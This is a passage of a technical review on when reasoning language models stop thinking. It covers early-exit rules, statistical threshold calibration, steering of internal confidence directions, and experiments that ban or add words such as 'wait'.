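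With this stronger model, DEER no longer improved accuracy on any benchmark, and on the AIME it solved five fewer problems out of 30. SpecExit saved the most on the easy sets and little on the AIME. The SpecExit abstract reports an average saving of 66 per cent, but that is closer to its best result, which was for a distilled version of R1 on GSM8K.

Confidence alone was a poor signal for when to stop. A version of SpecExit that used only its confidence prediction saved the most tokens but lost accuracy on the harder benchmarks. On complicated problems, predicted confidence was high while the model was still summarizing the question, and fell once the model began the detailed work.

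### Comparison with a fixed cut

Dong and colleagues compared several signals with the simplest alternative, cutting every trace at the same number of tokens. They also trained a rule, LearnStop, that combines the number of tokens so far, the confidence and stability of the forced answers, and how often words such as "wait" appear. Each method was allowed to lose the full trace's correct answer on at most 5 per cent of questions. The table shows the percentage of tokens saved with Qwen3-32B.

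| Benchmark | Fixed cut | Best single signal | Repeated answers | LearnStop | Accuracy lost by LearnStop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.6 | 38.5 | 23.8 | 50.6 | 2.9 |
| MATH-500 | 18.3 | 10.2 | 13.7 | 28.7 | 2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.4 | 25.6 | 26.8 | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.7 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 19.2 | 0.7 |

The "best single signal" column shows the result of choosing among four signals, including repeated answers. Its values can be lower than those in the repeated answers column because testing four signals at once requires stricter evidence for each.

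Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed cut saved an average of 20.5 per cent and LearnStop saved 22.7 per cent. Choosing among the single signals saved less than the fixed cut in 13 of these combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer can meet the 5 per cent limit only with a strict threshold, which stops few traces early.

The fixed cut did well on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, partly because the model gets many of them wrong. Shortening the traces for those questions saves tokens and can't lose a correct answer. The fixed cut did badly on GPQA-Diamond because the model settles on some correct answers very late, so the cut has to be late for every question.

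This seems to conflict with EAT's advantage over a fixed limit, but Dong and colleagues tested a different rule, which checked for low entropy at set checkpoints. They also chose thresholds on separate questions, while Wang, McInerney and colleagues compared the methods over a range of thresholds. Dong and colleagues also tested a rule that reads hidden states, and it had no stable advantage over the fixed cut. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it saved 14.1 per cent, compared with 13.7 for the fixed cut and 25.2 for LearnStop. The hidden-state rule used a simple linear classifier, so a better classifier might save more.

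### Setting the threshold

Researchers usually choose thresholds such as 0.95 by trial and error. *LYNX* (2025), which trains its own exit score, calls fixed thresholds brittle across datasets and temperatures. Dong and colleagues instead use a statistical procedure, Learn-then-Test, that limits how many correct answers can be lost by stopping early.

The operator first chooses a maximum share of lost questions, α, and collects n questions with known answers. For each candidate threshold, the operator counts the questions k that the full trace gets right and early exit gets wrong, then computes

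p = Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ k]

The p-value is the chance of seeing k or fewer losses if the true rate were α. A small value means the true rate is probably below α. With 200 questions and α = 5 per cent, four losses give p = 0.026 and five give 0.062, so a threshold with four losses passes at the 0.05 level and one with five does not. Even with no losses, the test needs at least 59 questions, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

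The operator tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, stops at the first failure, and uses the loosest one that passed. The chance that any accepted threshold exceeds the limit is then at most 5 per cent. The drop in accuracy can't exceed the share of lost questions, and it will be smaller if early exit also turns some wrong answers into right ones.

The guarantee holds only for questions like those in the calibration set. When Dong and colleagues moved LearnStop to another benchmark, it exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 cases, as did the fixed cut. Most failures came from moving to a benchmark with longer traces. For example, a LearnStop rule calibrated on GSM8K lost 21.6 per cent of the questions on MATH-500. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the average loss back under the limit in every case.

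*Conformal Thinking* (2026) adds a lower threshold, at which the model stops reasoning because its score is too low to justify continuing. This addresses the unsolvable questions on which EAT runs to the limit.

### Deciding before any reasoning

Correctly deciding from the question alone whether a model needs to reason would save even more. Tan and colleagues tested this by adapting early-exit methods to decide once, at the start. They gave three distilled versions of R1 a short, ready-made trace stating that the thinking was finished, computed each method's signal, and used it to choose between a full trace and none.

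For the 7B model on MATH-500, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Always reason | 93.0% | 0% |
| Never reason | 78.0% | 81% |
| Model's stated confidence | 82.6% | 57% |
| Repeated answers | 89.2% | 27% |
| DEER's confidence score | 93.2% | 5% |

The methods that saved many tokens lost accuracy. DEER's score preserved accuracy because it rarely led to skipping the reasoning. Yang, Si and colleagues applied DEER during the trace and shortened the same model's responses on the same benchmark by 44 per cent without losing accuracy, although their baseline was weaker.

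Deciding whether to stop is harder at the start because the trial answer is a guess made before any working. A low score may mean that the question is difficult, or just that the model hasn't yet done a simple calculation. A rule applied during the trace can also wait and check again, whereas a decision to skip the reasoning is final. Tan and colleagues chose the thresholds for DEER and similar methods by hand after seeing the results, so the methods would probably do worse in practice.

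The 32B model often didn't comply when told to skip its reasoning. On the 2025 AIME it wrote 25 per cent more tokens without a reasoning trace than with one, apparently because it reasoned in its answer instead.

### Reasoning that continues after the exit

Models can also keep reasoning after an exit partway through a trace. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted responses in which the model kept reasoning after the inserted end-of-thinking token and later produced another one. With DEER, this happened in 34 per cent of QwQ-32B's responses and 16 per cent of those from the 14B distilled version of R1, but in less than 3 per cent for Qwen3-14B and the 1.5B distilled model.

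On MATH-500, the 14B distilled model never continued reasoning after the trace when it had ended the trace itself. It rarely did so when DEER removed less than a fifth of the trace, but did so in about 40 per cent of cases when DEER removed more than nine tenths. The continued text was also longer when DEER had removed more reasoning (correlation 0.67). Counting only the tokens in the trace would therefore overstate how many tokens DEER saves.

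Koh and colleagues then increased the weight the model gave to the inserted token while it wrote its answer. On MATH-500, this stopped the extra reasoning in about four fifths of the 99 affected responses, but accuracy across those 99 fell from 91.9 to 79.8 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly in the other responses, so the intervention wasn't harmful in general. The drop suggests that some exits came too early and that the model had been recovering by continuing to reason.

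### Delays, cost and other kinds of task

Using fewer tokens doesn't always save time. Yang, Si and colleagues found that DEER cut response times by more than 40 per cent, but Yang, Bai and colleagues found it slower than full reasoning on four of their six benchmarks. On GSM8K, it used 32 per cent fewer tokens but took 48 per cent longer. Dong and colleagues found that response time fell in line with the number of tokens when the software could reuse its earlier computation, so the time saved may depend largely on the software.

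Repeated checks can also cancel the savings, because a customer who uses a model through an API may have to pay to resend the trace at each one. If resent text costs a quarter as much per token as new output, LearnStop with 14 checkpoints saves nothing on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, while the fixed cut still saves 23.6 per cent.

Code is harder to judge from a trial answer because the answer is long and much of it is predictable. If 10 tokens of a program have a probability of 0.6 and 190 have a probability of 1, DEER's confidence is 0.98, even though the uncertain tokens may decide whether the program works. Wang, McInerney and colleagues expect a similar problem for EAT, since the first token of a long program gives little information about the rest. With DEER, the 14B distilled model gained 4.3 points on one set of programming tasks, but Qwen3-4B lost 4.3 points on an extended version of that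 set. Essays and other open-ended work are also hard to judge because they may have no single answer to repeat or check.

### What the savings imply about the model's own stopping

The fixed cut ignores the model's state and still saves a fifth of the tokens. A rule must therefore save more than such a cut at the same risk before its savings are evidence that information about readiness was available. LearnStop beat the fixed cut by 10 to 17 points on math with the two Qwen3 models. Without its confidence features, its saving there fell by 9.7 points on average, so the probabilities of the forced answers carried some of the information. The exit results of Boppana and colleagues also suggest that models often continue after their answer is predictable.

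The models' own stopping therefore didn't use all the available information, at least if the aim was to save tokens, but it may have used some. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) compared two versions of DEER on MATH-500. One stopped when confidence in the trial answer was high, and the other stopped when the model produced the end-of-thinking token after its trial answer. The second was more accurate, which suggests that when a model stops is related to whether its answer is right. It might also have been more accurate because it stopped later.

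A model could base its stopping entirely on confidence and still waste tokens by this measure. For example, if a model always stops when its confidence reaches 0.99, a rule that stops it at 0.95 would shorten many of its traces, often without changing the answer. Savings from early exit therefore don't show whether a model uses its confidence to decide when to stop.

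## What happens when internal confidence is changed

When researchers raise a reasoning model's internal confidence partway through a trace, it backtracks less and finishes sooner. Lowering it has the opposite effect. This is the strongest evidence that something like uncertainty can cause backtracking, though it is weaker evidence that models normally control their reasoning this way. The signal that researchers change may also be closer to a readiness to stop than to the model's estimate of whether its answer is right.

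These results come from steering experiments, in which a researcher has the model continue the same trace with and without a vector added to its activations. A consistent difference between the continuations must come from the vector, not from a common cause such as problem difficulty, which could explain the correlations described so far. It can still be unclear what the vector changed in the model.

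### Stated confidence at answer proposals

Most of the evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who used Qwen3-32B, the 32B distilled version of R1 (R1-Distill), and Olmo 3 32B Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The models attempted up to 200 problems from each of five sets and tried each problem four times. Three sets were math (GSM8K, the 2026 AIME and a harder collection called OMEGA), and the others were GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

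About 87 per cent of the traces contained only one distinct answer. In these traces, R1-Distill still proposed that answer 4.7 times on average, Qwen3 6.0 times and Olmo 8.6 times. At most proposals, then, the model either stops or checks the same answer again, rather than choosing between answers.

To test whether uncertainty drives that choice, the researchers compared the 0-to-9 confidence rating with commitment. The rank correlation was only 0.15 across all proposals, out of a possible 0.59, and 0.22 within traces, out of a possible 0.57. The maximums are below 1 because each trace has one final proposal and usually many earlier ones.

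Even the correlation within traces may overstate the link. The proposal a model commits to is always the last one in the trace, so anything that rises along a trace will correlate with commitment, whether or not it affects the decision to stop. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation across proposals was almost zero (0.01). The entropy of the proposal sentence was not significantly related to commitment either.

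### Extracting a confidence direction

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the rating was a crude measure of something clearer in the hidden states. They split the proposals at the median rating, took 100 from each half, and subtracted the average hidden state of one group from that of the other:

v = (1/|M⁺|) Σ h(p) − (1/|M⁻|) Σ h(q)

Here M⁺ is the set of high-confidence proposals p, M⁻ is the set of low-confidence proposals q, and h is the hidden state at the end of the sentence that asks for a rating. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. If the high-confidence states were (5, 2) and (7, 2) and the low-confidence states were (1, 1) and (3, 3), the averages would be (6, 2) and (2, 2). Subtracting the second from the first would give v = (4, 0). The second entry of v is 0 because the second number has the same average in both groups.

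To steer the model, they added v to the hidden state at one layer, or subtracted it. The strength of the change, α, is the length of the added or subtracted vector divided by the average length of the hidden states at that layer.

Subtracting the vector lowered the ratings by 3.3 to 5.2 points, depending on the model. Adding it raised them by only about one point, because many were already close to 9. Vectors based on a 1-to-100 scale or on the words "low", "medium" and "high" worked about as well, so the original vector doesn't just encode particular digits.

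The researchers extracted the direction at a point where the text contains a question about confidence, but wanted to use it where there is no such question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this to work. It reports evidence from two conventional models that confidence forms automatically while the model answers, and that the model retrieves it later if prompted to state it.

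### Effects on the next word

Cheng and colleagues then steered the last token of a proposal and measured the probability that the next word would be a backtracking marker. For comparison, they built a commitment direction by subtracting the average hidden state at mid-trace proposals from the average at final ones. The table shows the difference in this probability between steering up and steering down with each model's best direction.

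| | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking probability, confidence direction (points) | 58.5 | 64.5 | 74.4 |
| Backtracking probability, commitment direction (points) | 55.6 | 64.1 | 81.4 |
| Confidence rating, confidence direction | 4.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence rating, commitment direction | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as a direction fitted to commitment itself, even though the researchers built the confidence direction without any information about backtracking. The commitment direction, however, barely changed the ratings.

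One explanation is that the choice of word follows from confidence, so changing confidence would change the word, but changing the word would not change confidence. To see what each direction represents, the researchers passed it through the model's final step, which turns hidden states into token probabilities. Adding Olmo's confidence direction favoured words such as "flawless", while subtracting it favoured words such as "questionable". Subtracting the commitment direction favoured "However" and "But".

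The failed transfer isn't strong evidence for this order of events, though. A vector that mainly promotes or suppresses "But" will do little when the next token must be a digit, so the commitment direction might not change the ratings even if confidence and commitment were closely connected inside the model.

Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Confident proposals tend to come later in a trace, so the direction might have encoded position. When the researchers rebuilt the direction from groups matched by position, it kept 89 per cent of the effect on backtracking. They also built a direction from the backtracking probability itself. It changed that probability more than any other direction but had little effect on the ratings, so the confidence direction doesn't just encode the next word.

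The paper doesn't report a test with random vectors of the same size, but random disruption is an unlikely explanation because adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects. The size of the effect depended on which problems were used to find the confidence direction. In Olmo, a direction from the AIME changed the probability of backtracking by 58.5 percentage points, while one from GPQA changed it by only 24, even though directions from different problem sets were very similar.

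Steering can greatly change the model's next word without making it stop reasoning. At proposals where Qwen3 was about to backtrack, steering with α = 1 cut the probability of a backtracking marker, such as "wait" or "but", from 83 to 13 per cent. But the trace ended within the next 128 tokens only 22 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent. The model often carried on reasoning without a marker.

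Cheng and colleagues also compared steering with changes to the text. Adding a confident sentence after the proposal made Qwen3 end the trace 34 per cent of the time, more often than steering did. A neutral sentence, "So the answer is" followed by the answer, had most of the same effect, at 25 per cent. Repeating the answer therefore seems to make the model more likely to stop, even when the repetition expresses no extra confidence. For lowering confidence, steering worked better than adding hedged sentences.

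### Effects on the rest of the trace

In a more realistic test, the researchers steered every token the model wrote after a proposal. The table shows how this changed the rest of the trace after mid-trace proposals, relative to an unsteered continuation from the same point.

| Model | Higher confidence: tokens | Higher confidence: proposals | Lower confidence: tokens | Lower confidence: proposals |
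|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −1,906 | −6.2 | +3,472 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3 | −618 | −2.0 | +2,183 | +4.9 |
| R1-Distill | −1,446 | −4.4 | +1,877 | +3.3 |
| Average | −1,323 | −4.2 | +2,511 | +4.8 |

One example is a competition problem whose answer is 107. Without steering, Olmo proposed 107 and then wrote that the answer to an Olympiad problem might be smaller. When steered toward higher confidence, it wrote that it had consistently arrived at 107 and ended the trace. When steered toward lower confidence, R1-Distill started reworking a grade-school problem about lunch money that it had already solved and checked.

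Accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points in these tests, partly because the researchers chose strengths that kept it stable. Olmo tolerated a wide range of positive strengths, but at α = 0.75, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its traces got longer instead of shorter. Subtracting the vector with α = −0.5 lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 41 points and added over 14,000 tokens. Results at high strengths may therefore show a model breaking down rather than a very confident or doubtful one.

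Stable accuracy can also hide changes in both directions. The researchers looked separately at wrong proposals on problems that the model got right in some trace, and at right proposals on problems that it sometimes got wrong. Adding up their counts for the three models gives these results:

| | Lower confidence | No steering | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals that ended in a right answer | 18.3% | 16.3% | 13.0% |
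| Right proposals that ended in a wrong answer | 11.2% | 8.9% | 6.9% |

A less confident model corrected slightly more errors but also abandoned slightly more right answers. The changes are only two or three points each and come from 186 wrong proposals and 163 right ones, so their exact size is uncertain. They still show how a model could backtrack much more without becoming more accurate.

### Steering from the first token

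A user can't know in advance where the proposals will occur, so Cheng and colleagues also steered whole traces with α = 0.1. This shortened responses by 8.4 per cent in Qwen3, 15.2 per cent in Olmo and 20.0 per cent in R1-Distill. Accuracy fell by 0.4, 2.3 and 1.2 points respectively.

The losses were mostly on harder math. Olmo's accuracy on the AIME fell from 80.8 to 75.8 per cent, and the researchers suggest that the model became too confident at early steps where backtracking would have helped. That drop was six of 120 attempts, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. The clearest loss was R1-Distill's on OMEGA, where the interval was a loss of 2.1 to 7.8 points.

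Delaying the intervention until the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy on average, but reduced the token savings to between 3 and 10 per cent. It also left most GSM8K traces unchanged, because they end long before that point. As a way to save tokens, this is no better than cutting every trace at the same length, which saved about a fifth in tests by Dong and colleagues. It is useful as evidence that confidence affects length even when the experimenter doesn't choose the moment.

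### Whether models normally use the direction

Steering shows what happens when an experimenter changes the hidden states, but not what changes those states in ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that models may not naturally use the direction as much as steering does.

One reason for caution is that the large effects on the next word came from the stronger setting, which may push the model into states it would never reach on its own. If the added vector is at right angles to the hidden state, a vector of equal length turns the hidden state by 45 degrees, while one a tenth as long (α = 0.1) turns it by about 6 degrees. The effects on whole traces are more convincing in this respect because they appeared at the weaker setting.

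The researchers also measured how far the hidden state at each proposal lay along the confidence direction in unsteered traces. This projection had a rank correlation with commitment of 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3, where the maximum possible was 0.87. On the same proposals, the stated rating had correlations of 0.33 and 0.26. The hidden states therefore seem to contain a better predictor of stopping than the stated rating.

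In R1-Distill, however, the correlation was 0.00, although steering changed backtracking more in this model than in the other two. Steering along a direction can evidently have a large effect on backtracking even if the projection onto that direction doesn't distinguish the proposals at which the model stops from those at which it continues. The projection did correlate with the probability of a backtracking marker in R1-Distill (−0.46). Olmo and Qwen3 had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and R1-Distill did not, which might explain the difference between the models, but three models are too few to tell.

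Traces can also end for reasons other than confidence. Some unsteered traces stop with a remark such as "Given how much time I have spent", followed by an answer with no claim of certainty. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high confidence may be enough to make a model commit but isn't necessary. They also doubt that a single direction can capture all of a model's confidence. *U-Space*, for example, separates uncertainty into four categories and induces it by steering along a direction for each. A single confidence direction may mix several of these categories.

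The effect of steering also depends on where in the trace it happens. Zur and colleagues found that a model was easier to steer at tokens where its outcome was more uncertain. They conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. Some of this correlation would arise from arithmetic alone, because a push that raises a probability from 50 to 88 per cent raises a probability of 99 per cent only to 99.9. Steering may therefore have a weak effect late in a trace because the probability has little room to change, even if confidence still matters.

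### Backtracking that doesn't improve accuracy

Removing a signal is a better test of whether a model normally uses it than adding one, because it shows how the model behaves without it. The experiment mentioned earlier from *Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 workshop paper, removed a signal and roughly halved backtracking without changing accuracy. This held for models trained by reinforcement learning, on both math and other reasoning. The paper also reports that the decision to change course comes before the model writes "wait" or "actually".

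The paper then traces the mechanism in one model and divides it into four parts: a sensor, a part that evaluates whether the reasoning so far is correct, a gate that combines their outputs, and a part that produces the marker. All but the gate were already present in the base model, before reinforcement learning. Similarly, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in a base model that triggers backtracking in the reasoning model built from it.

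If this account is right, backtracking depends partly on an internal estimate of correctness but doesn't make the model more accurate. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 80 of 100 problems. It backtracks after 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 20 of the 80 right ones, so a wrong answer is three times as likely to trigger a backtrack. Rechecking corrects one wrong answer and changes one right answer to a wrong one. The model's accuracy is therefore 80 per cent with or without backtracking.

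A model can fail this way if it is better at detecting that something is wrong than at identifying the error. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest this, since Qwen3-8B usually repeated or ignored an early error after building an answer on it. The doubt may also be mistaken, in which case a recheck can at best produce the same answer.

Calling backtracking "decorative" is still a strong claim given this evidence, because about half of it remained after the intervention, and that half may have been the more useful one. Backtracking can also have benefits that accuracy doesn't measure. For example, Yoon and colleagues found that stated confidence became less reliable without backtracking and alternatives in the trace.

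The paper also seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues, who changed backtracking by steering along a single direction. It reports that changing the hidden states along a few directions does not recreate the gate, which requires changes along many directions at once. Cheng and colleagues' vector may act before the gate, for example on the estimate of correctness, or after it, on the choice of words. The two studies also used different methods, and the four-part mechanism may be specific to the one model in which the paper traced it.

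### Different states behind the same word

Even if uncertainty causes some backtracks, other internal states can also lead a model to write "wait". Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for such states in the 8B Llama version of R1. They compared it with its base model using a crosscoder, a small network that breaks hidden states into many separate features and finds those shared by two models. The team identified a small set of features that made "wait" more or less likely as the next token.

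Changing these features made the model start again from the beginning, recall prior knowledge, express uncertainty or double-check its work, depending on the feature. Only one of these directly expresses uncertainty, although an unsure model might do any of them. This may help explain why studies that count every "wait" find a weak link between the word and uncertainty.

### Confidence and declining to answer

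The best evidence that models use confidence to control their behavior comes from a simpler decision, whether to answer a question or decline. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave conventional models factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. The models answered without a reasoning trace.

GPT-4o's confidence on a first pass, when it had to answer, predicted whether it would decline to answer on the second. Confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, which was measured by how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs. Once the analysis included confidence, difficulty added little to the prediction. Most studies of backtracking lack this kind of control for difficulty.

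The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B with a confidence vector. The model declined 28 per cent of the questions without steering, 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence. The added vector was at most 6 per cent as long as a typical hidden state, far smaller than the one Cheng and colleagues used to change the next word. About half of the extra answers the model gave as its confidence was raised were right, whereas guessing would have got about a quarter right, so at low confidence it declined many questions it could have answered.

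It is less clear that the vector represents confidence alone. The researchers built it by contrasting questions with a large and a small margin, where

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of declining

A vector built this way contains a tendency to decline to answer as well as doubt about the answer. The researchers attribute 67 per cent of its effect to a shift in confidence and 26 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But their measure of the shift in confidence also includes the probability of declining. Because the model chooses whichever option is most probable, this measure is nearly the same as the outcome it is meant to explain.

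The study's distinction between confidence and the rule for acting on it is still useful for reasoning traces. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, and it declined more often as they raised the threshold. A model can thus decline more often because it is less sure or because it requires more certainty. Similarly, a vector could shorten a trace by making the model surer of its answer or by making it willing to stop while less sure.

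### Confidence or readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asks which of these a model's stated confidence reflects. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Only afterwards did it learn that it could either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted this decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was right:

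gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The gap averaged 0.16 across eight models and several sets of questions. It was positive in 15 of 16 tests with reasoning models, including Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS 120B. The average gap was close to zero for confidence based on the probabilities of the answer options.

A positive gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. If a model declines whenever its estimate falls below 50 per cent, the estimate will predict the decision perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that the option probabilities could explain. In the conventional models, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). An imperfect estimate of correctness should still have predicted both to some degree, or neither.

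The hidden states showed a similar split. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted whether the model would later decline with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen that declining was an option. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only about 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Kumaran also steered the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction not shared with the option probabilities, which changed how often the model declined.

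This suggests another reading of Cheng and colleagues' results, because they built their vector from stated confidence. If stated confidence mostly reflects readiness to stand by an answer, the vector may have increased that readiness directly. That would explain why the model stopped sooner, and the experiment would provide little evidence about uncertainty.

Some of their findings count against this reading. The confidence direction was almost perpendicular to the commitment direction and favoured words that describe how good something is rather than whether to stop. But their commitment direction may mostly represent connecting words such as "But", so a separate signal for readiness could still exist. Kumaran's evidence is also weaker for reasoning models. Option probabilities predict correctness poorly once a model has written a long trace, and the experiments on hidden states used Gemma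 4 without reasoning. Showing an answer to a user is also a different decision from ending a trace.

If uncertainty drives backtracking, a reader who sees a long run of rechecks in a trace has reason to doubt the answer. If readiness to stop drives it instead, the rechecks may reflect only how much checking the model has learned to do before it finishes.

The closest existing evidence on whether steering changes answer uncertainty comes from wrong proposals that Cheng and colleagues continued several times. When they steered confidence higher, the share of continuations that ended on the proposed answer rose from 80 to 87 per cent in Olmo and from 72 to 80 per cent in R1-Distill, but didn't rise in Qwen3. Olmo and R1-Distill may have become surer of their answers, or they may have stopped before they had a chance to change them. Measuring answer uncertainty by forcing an answer immediately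 after steering would help to separate these explanations, because the models would have no further reasoning to cut short.

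## What happens when expressions of doubt are added or removed

Banning words such as "wait" shortens a reasoning model's traces. Accuracy often changes little, because the model can still check its work using different words. Adding expressions of doubt makes a model reconsider, which helps after an error but hurts after a correct step. The most detailed evidence on added doubt comes from conventional models, whose stated confidence hardly falls when they make a mistake.

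### Banning the words

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tested a method called NoWait. They collected frequent words from QwQ-32B's traces on the 2025 AIME and settled on a list of 17, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "maybe". For each model, they found every token containing one of these words and removed unrelated matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". As the model writes, NoWait sets the raw scores of the tokens that were kept to a large negative number, so the model almost never produces them.

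The table shows accuracy before and after the ban, and the share of tokens it saved. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than the AIME.

| Model | AMC 2023: accuracy | Saved | AIME 2024: accuracy | Saved | AIME 2025: accuracy | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 30% | 73.3 → 71.3 | 16% | 66.7 → 68.0 | 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 29% | 70.0 → 69.3 | 26% | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23% |
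| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 13% | 81.3 → 83.3 | 16% | 66.7 → 64.4 | 14% |

The researchers ran each model five times, so even the largest AIME change, 3.3 points, amounts to about five attempts out of 150. The six AIME changes average to a gain of 0.3 points, so they show no sign of a general loss, and the individual changes are too small to interpret.

The ban hurt other models more. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images, wrote about half as much but lost 3.4 points on average over four benchmarks, and 7.3 points on one of them. Three smaller Qwen3 models, trained to reason by distillation, lost more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on the banned words to organize their reasoning, while models trained by reinforcement learning don't. But the distilled models were also smaller, so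 the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training and size.

### Results that disagree

*Oops, Wait* reports accuracy losses in larger models too. It banned words that began paragraphs more often in wrong traces than in right ones. Banning "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if" lowered the 32B distilled version of R1's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 from 81.0 to 77.3 per cent. Banning five words associated with right answers, such as "therefore" and "first", lowered it by only 0.8 points.

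QwQ-32B's score fell from 74.7 to 70.1 per cent, which seems to contradict the NoWait results for the same model. However, the words QwQ was prevented from writing were "this", "if", "in", "the" and "alternatively", not "wait" or "but". A model that can't write "the" or "if" may do worse for reasons unrelated to doubt. The result for distilled R1 is harder to dismiss, though it was also prevented from writing "if" and "in".

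In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) banned about 35 words in two smaller distilled versions of R1. The 7B model gained two to three points on three of four test sets and lost about two on GSM8K. The 1.5B model lost five points on the 2024 AIME and three on GSM8K. The tests cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, which favoured shorter traces. The 7B model normally averages far more than that on the AIME, so a ban could raise accuracy just by letting more responses finish.

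The shortening seems to depend on banning words of doubt in particular. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, making 50 such words less likely shortened the traces of compressed models and maintained or improved accuracy, whatever the strength of the penalty. Penalizing random tokens had a negligible effect. Yu and colleagues also tried banning random words, such as "near" and "large", and got lower accuracy than when they banned words of doubt.

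### Checking without the words

Banning the words removes only some of the checking. Yu and colleagues used another language model to classify the responses and found that banning the words eliminated checking from almost none of the 7B model's responses on GSM8K. In one response, the model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem and changed its answer. Asking the model to avoid the words was less reliable than blocking them, and on some tests it wrote "wait" more often after the request.

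The checks that remain under the ban may be the more useful ones. In an AMC problem from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B normally worked through the same algebra five times. With the ban, it discarded a false solution, tested the other in both original equations and stopped. They suggest that the ban raises the model's threshold for reconsidering, so that it checks only when it has a stronger reason to. That would fit the results, but one example is weak evidence, and they didn't measure how uncertain the model was at the checks that the ban removed.

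Removing the tendency to hesitate, not just the words that express it, shortens responses further. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) built a more interpretable approximation of a reasoning model and switched off the internal features that promote hesitation. "Wait" became about a tenth as common, and average length fell from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens, without hurting accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original model reduced accuracy slightly more. The reduction in length is larger than NoWait's on mathematics, perhaps because a model without the tendency is less likely to use substitute words.

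### Appending "Wait"

Budget forcing does the opposite by appending "Wait" when the model is about to stop. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to make s1, a model trained to reason on only about 1,000 example traces, think for longer. Podolak and Verma also used it to control thinking length.

Later work found that the benefit depends on the model. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tried budget forcing on other model families and report that it helps in some cases but not in others. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) inserted "Wait" just before the final answer of Qwen3-14B-Base, which has had no reasoning training, and found it ineffective. They suggest that the word came too late to change reasoning that was already finished.

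*Oops, Wait* offers an explanation of why s1 benefits from added "waits". It compares s1.1, a later version of s1, with the 32B distilled R1, which was trained on about 800,000 examples. Before the jump in the answer's probability, s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" as the distilled R1, but each was about a quarter as likely to lead to a large rise in that probability. The paper proposes that the jump comes once the number of "waits" passes some internal threshold, so adding more helps.

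Extra "waits" would help even without a threshold if each one gave the model a small, independent chance of finding the answer. With a 2 per cent chance each, ten extra "waits" would lead the model to the answer about 18 per cent of the time. A model whose own "waits" are better placed would gain less from extra ones.

Budget forcing also adds doubt whether or not the answer is wrong. In tests by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, a request to reconsider changed many right answers as well as wrong ones. The value of adding doubt therefore depends on how well it can be aimed at errors.

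### Noticing an error

To correct itself, a model must notice an error and then act on its doubt. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) tested these abilities separately in four conventional models. The largest was Phi-4, with 14.7 billion parameters, and the other three (Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) were about half that size. The models made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. After every step, the model had to state how confident it was in that step and in all its work so far.

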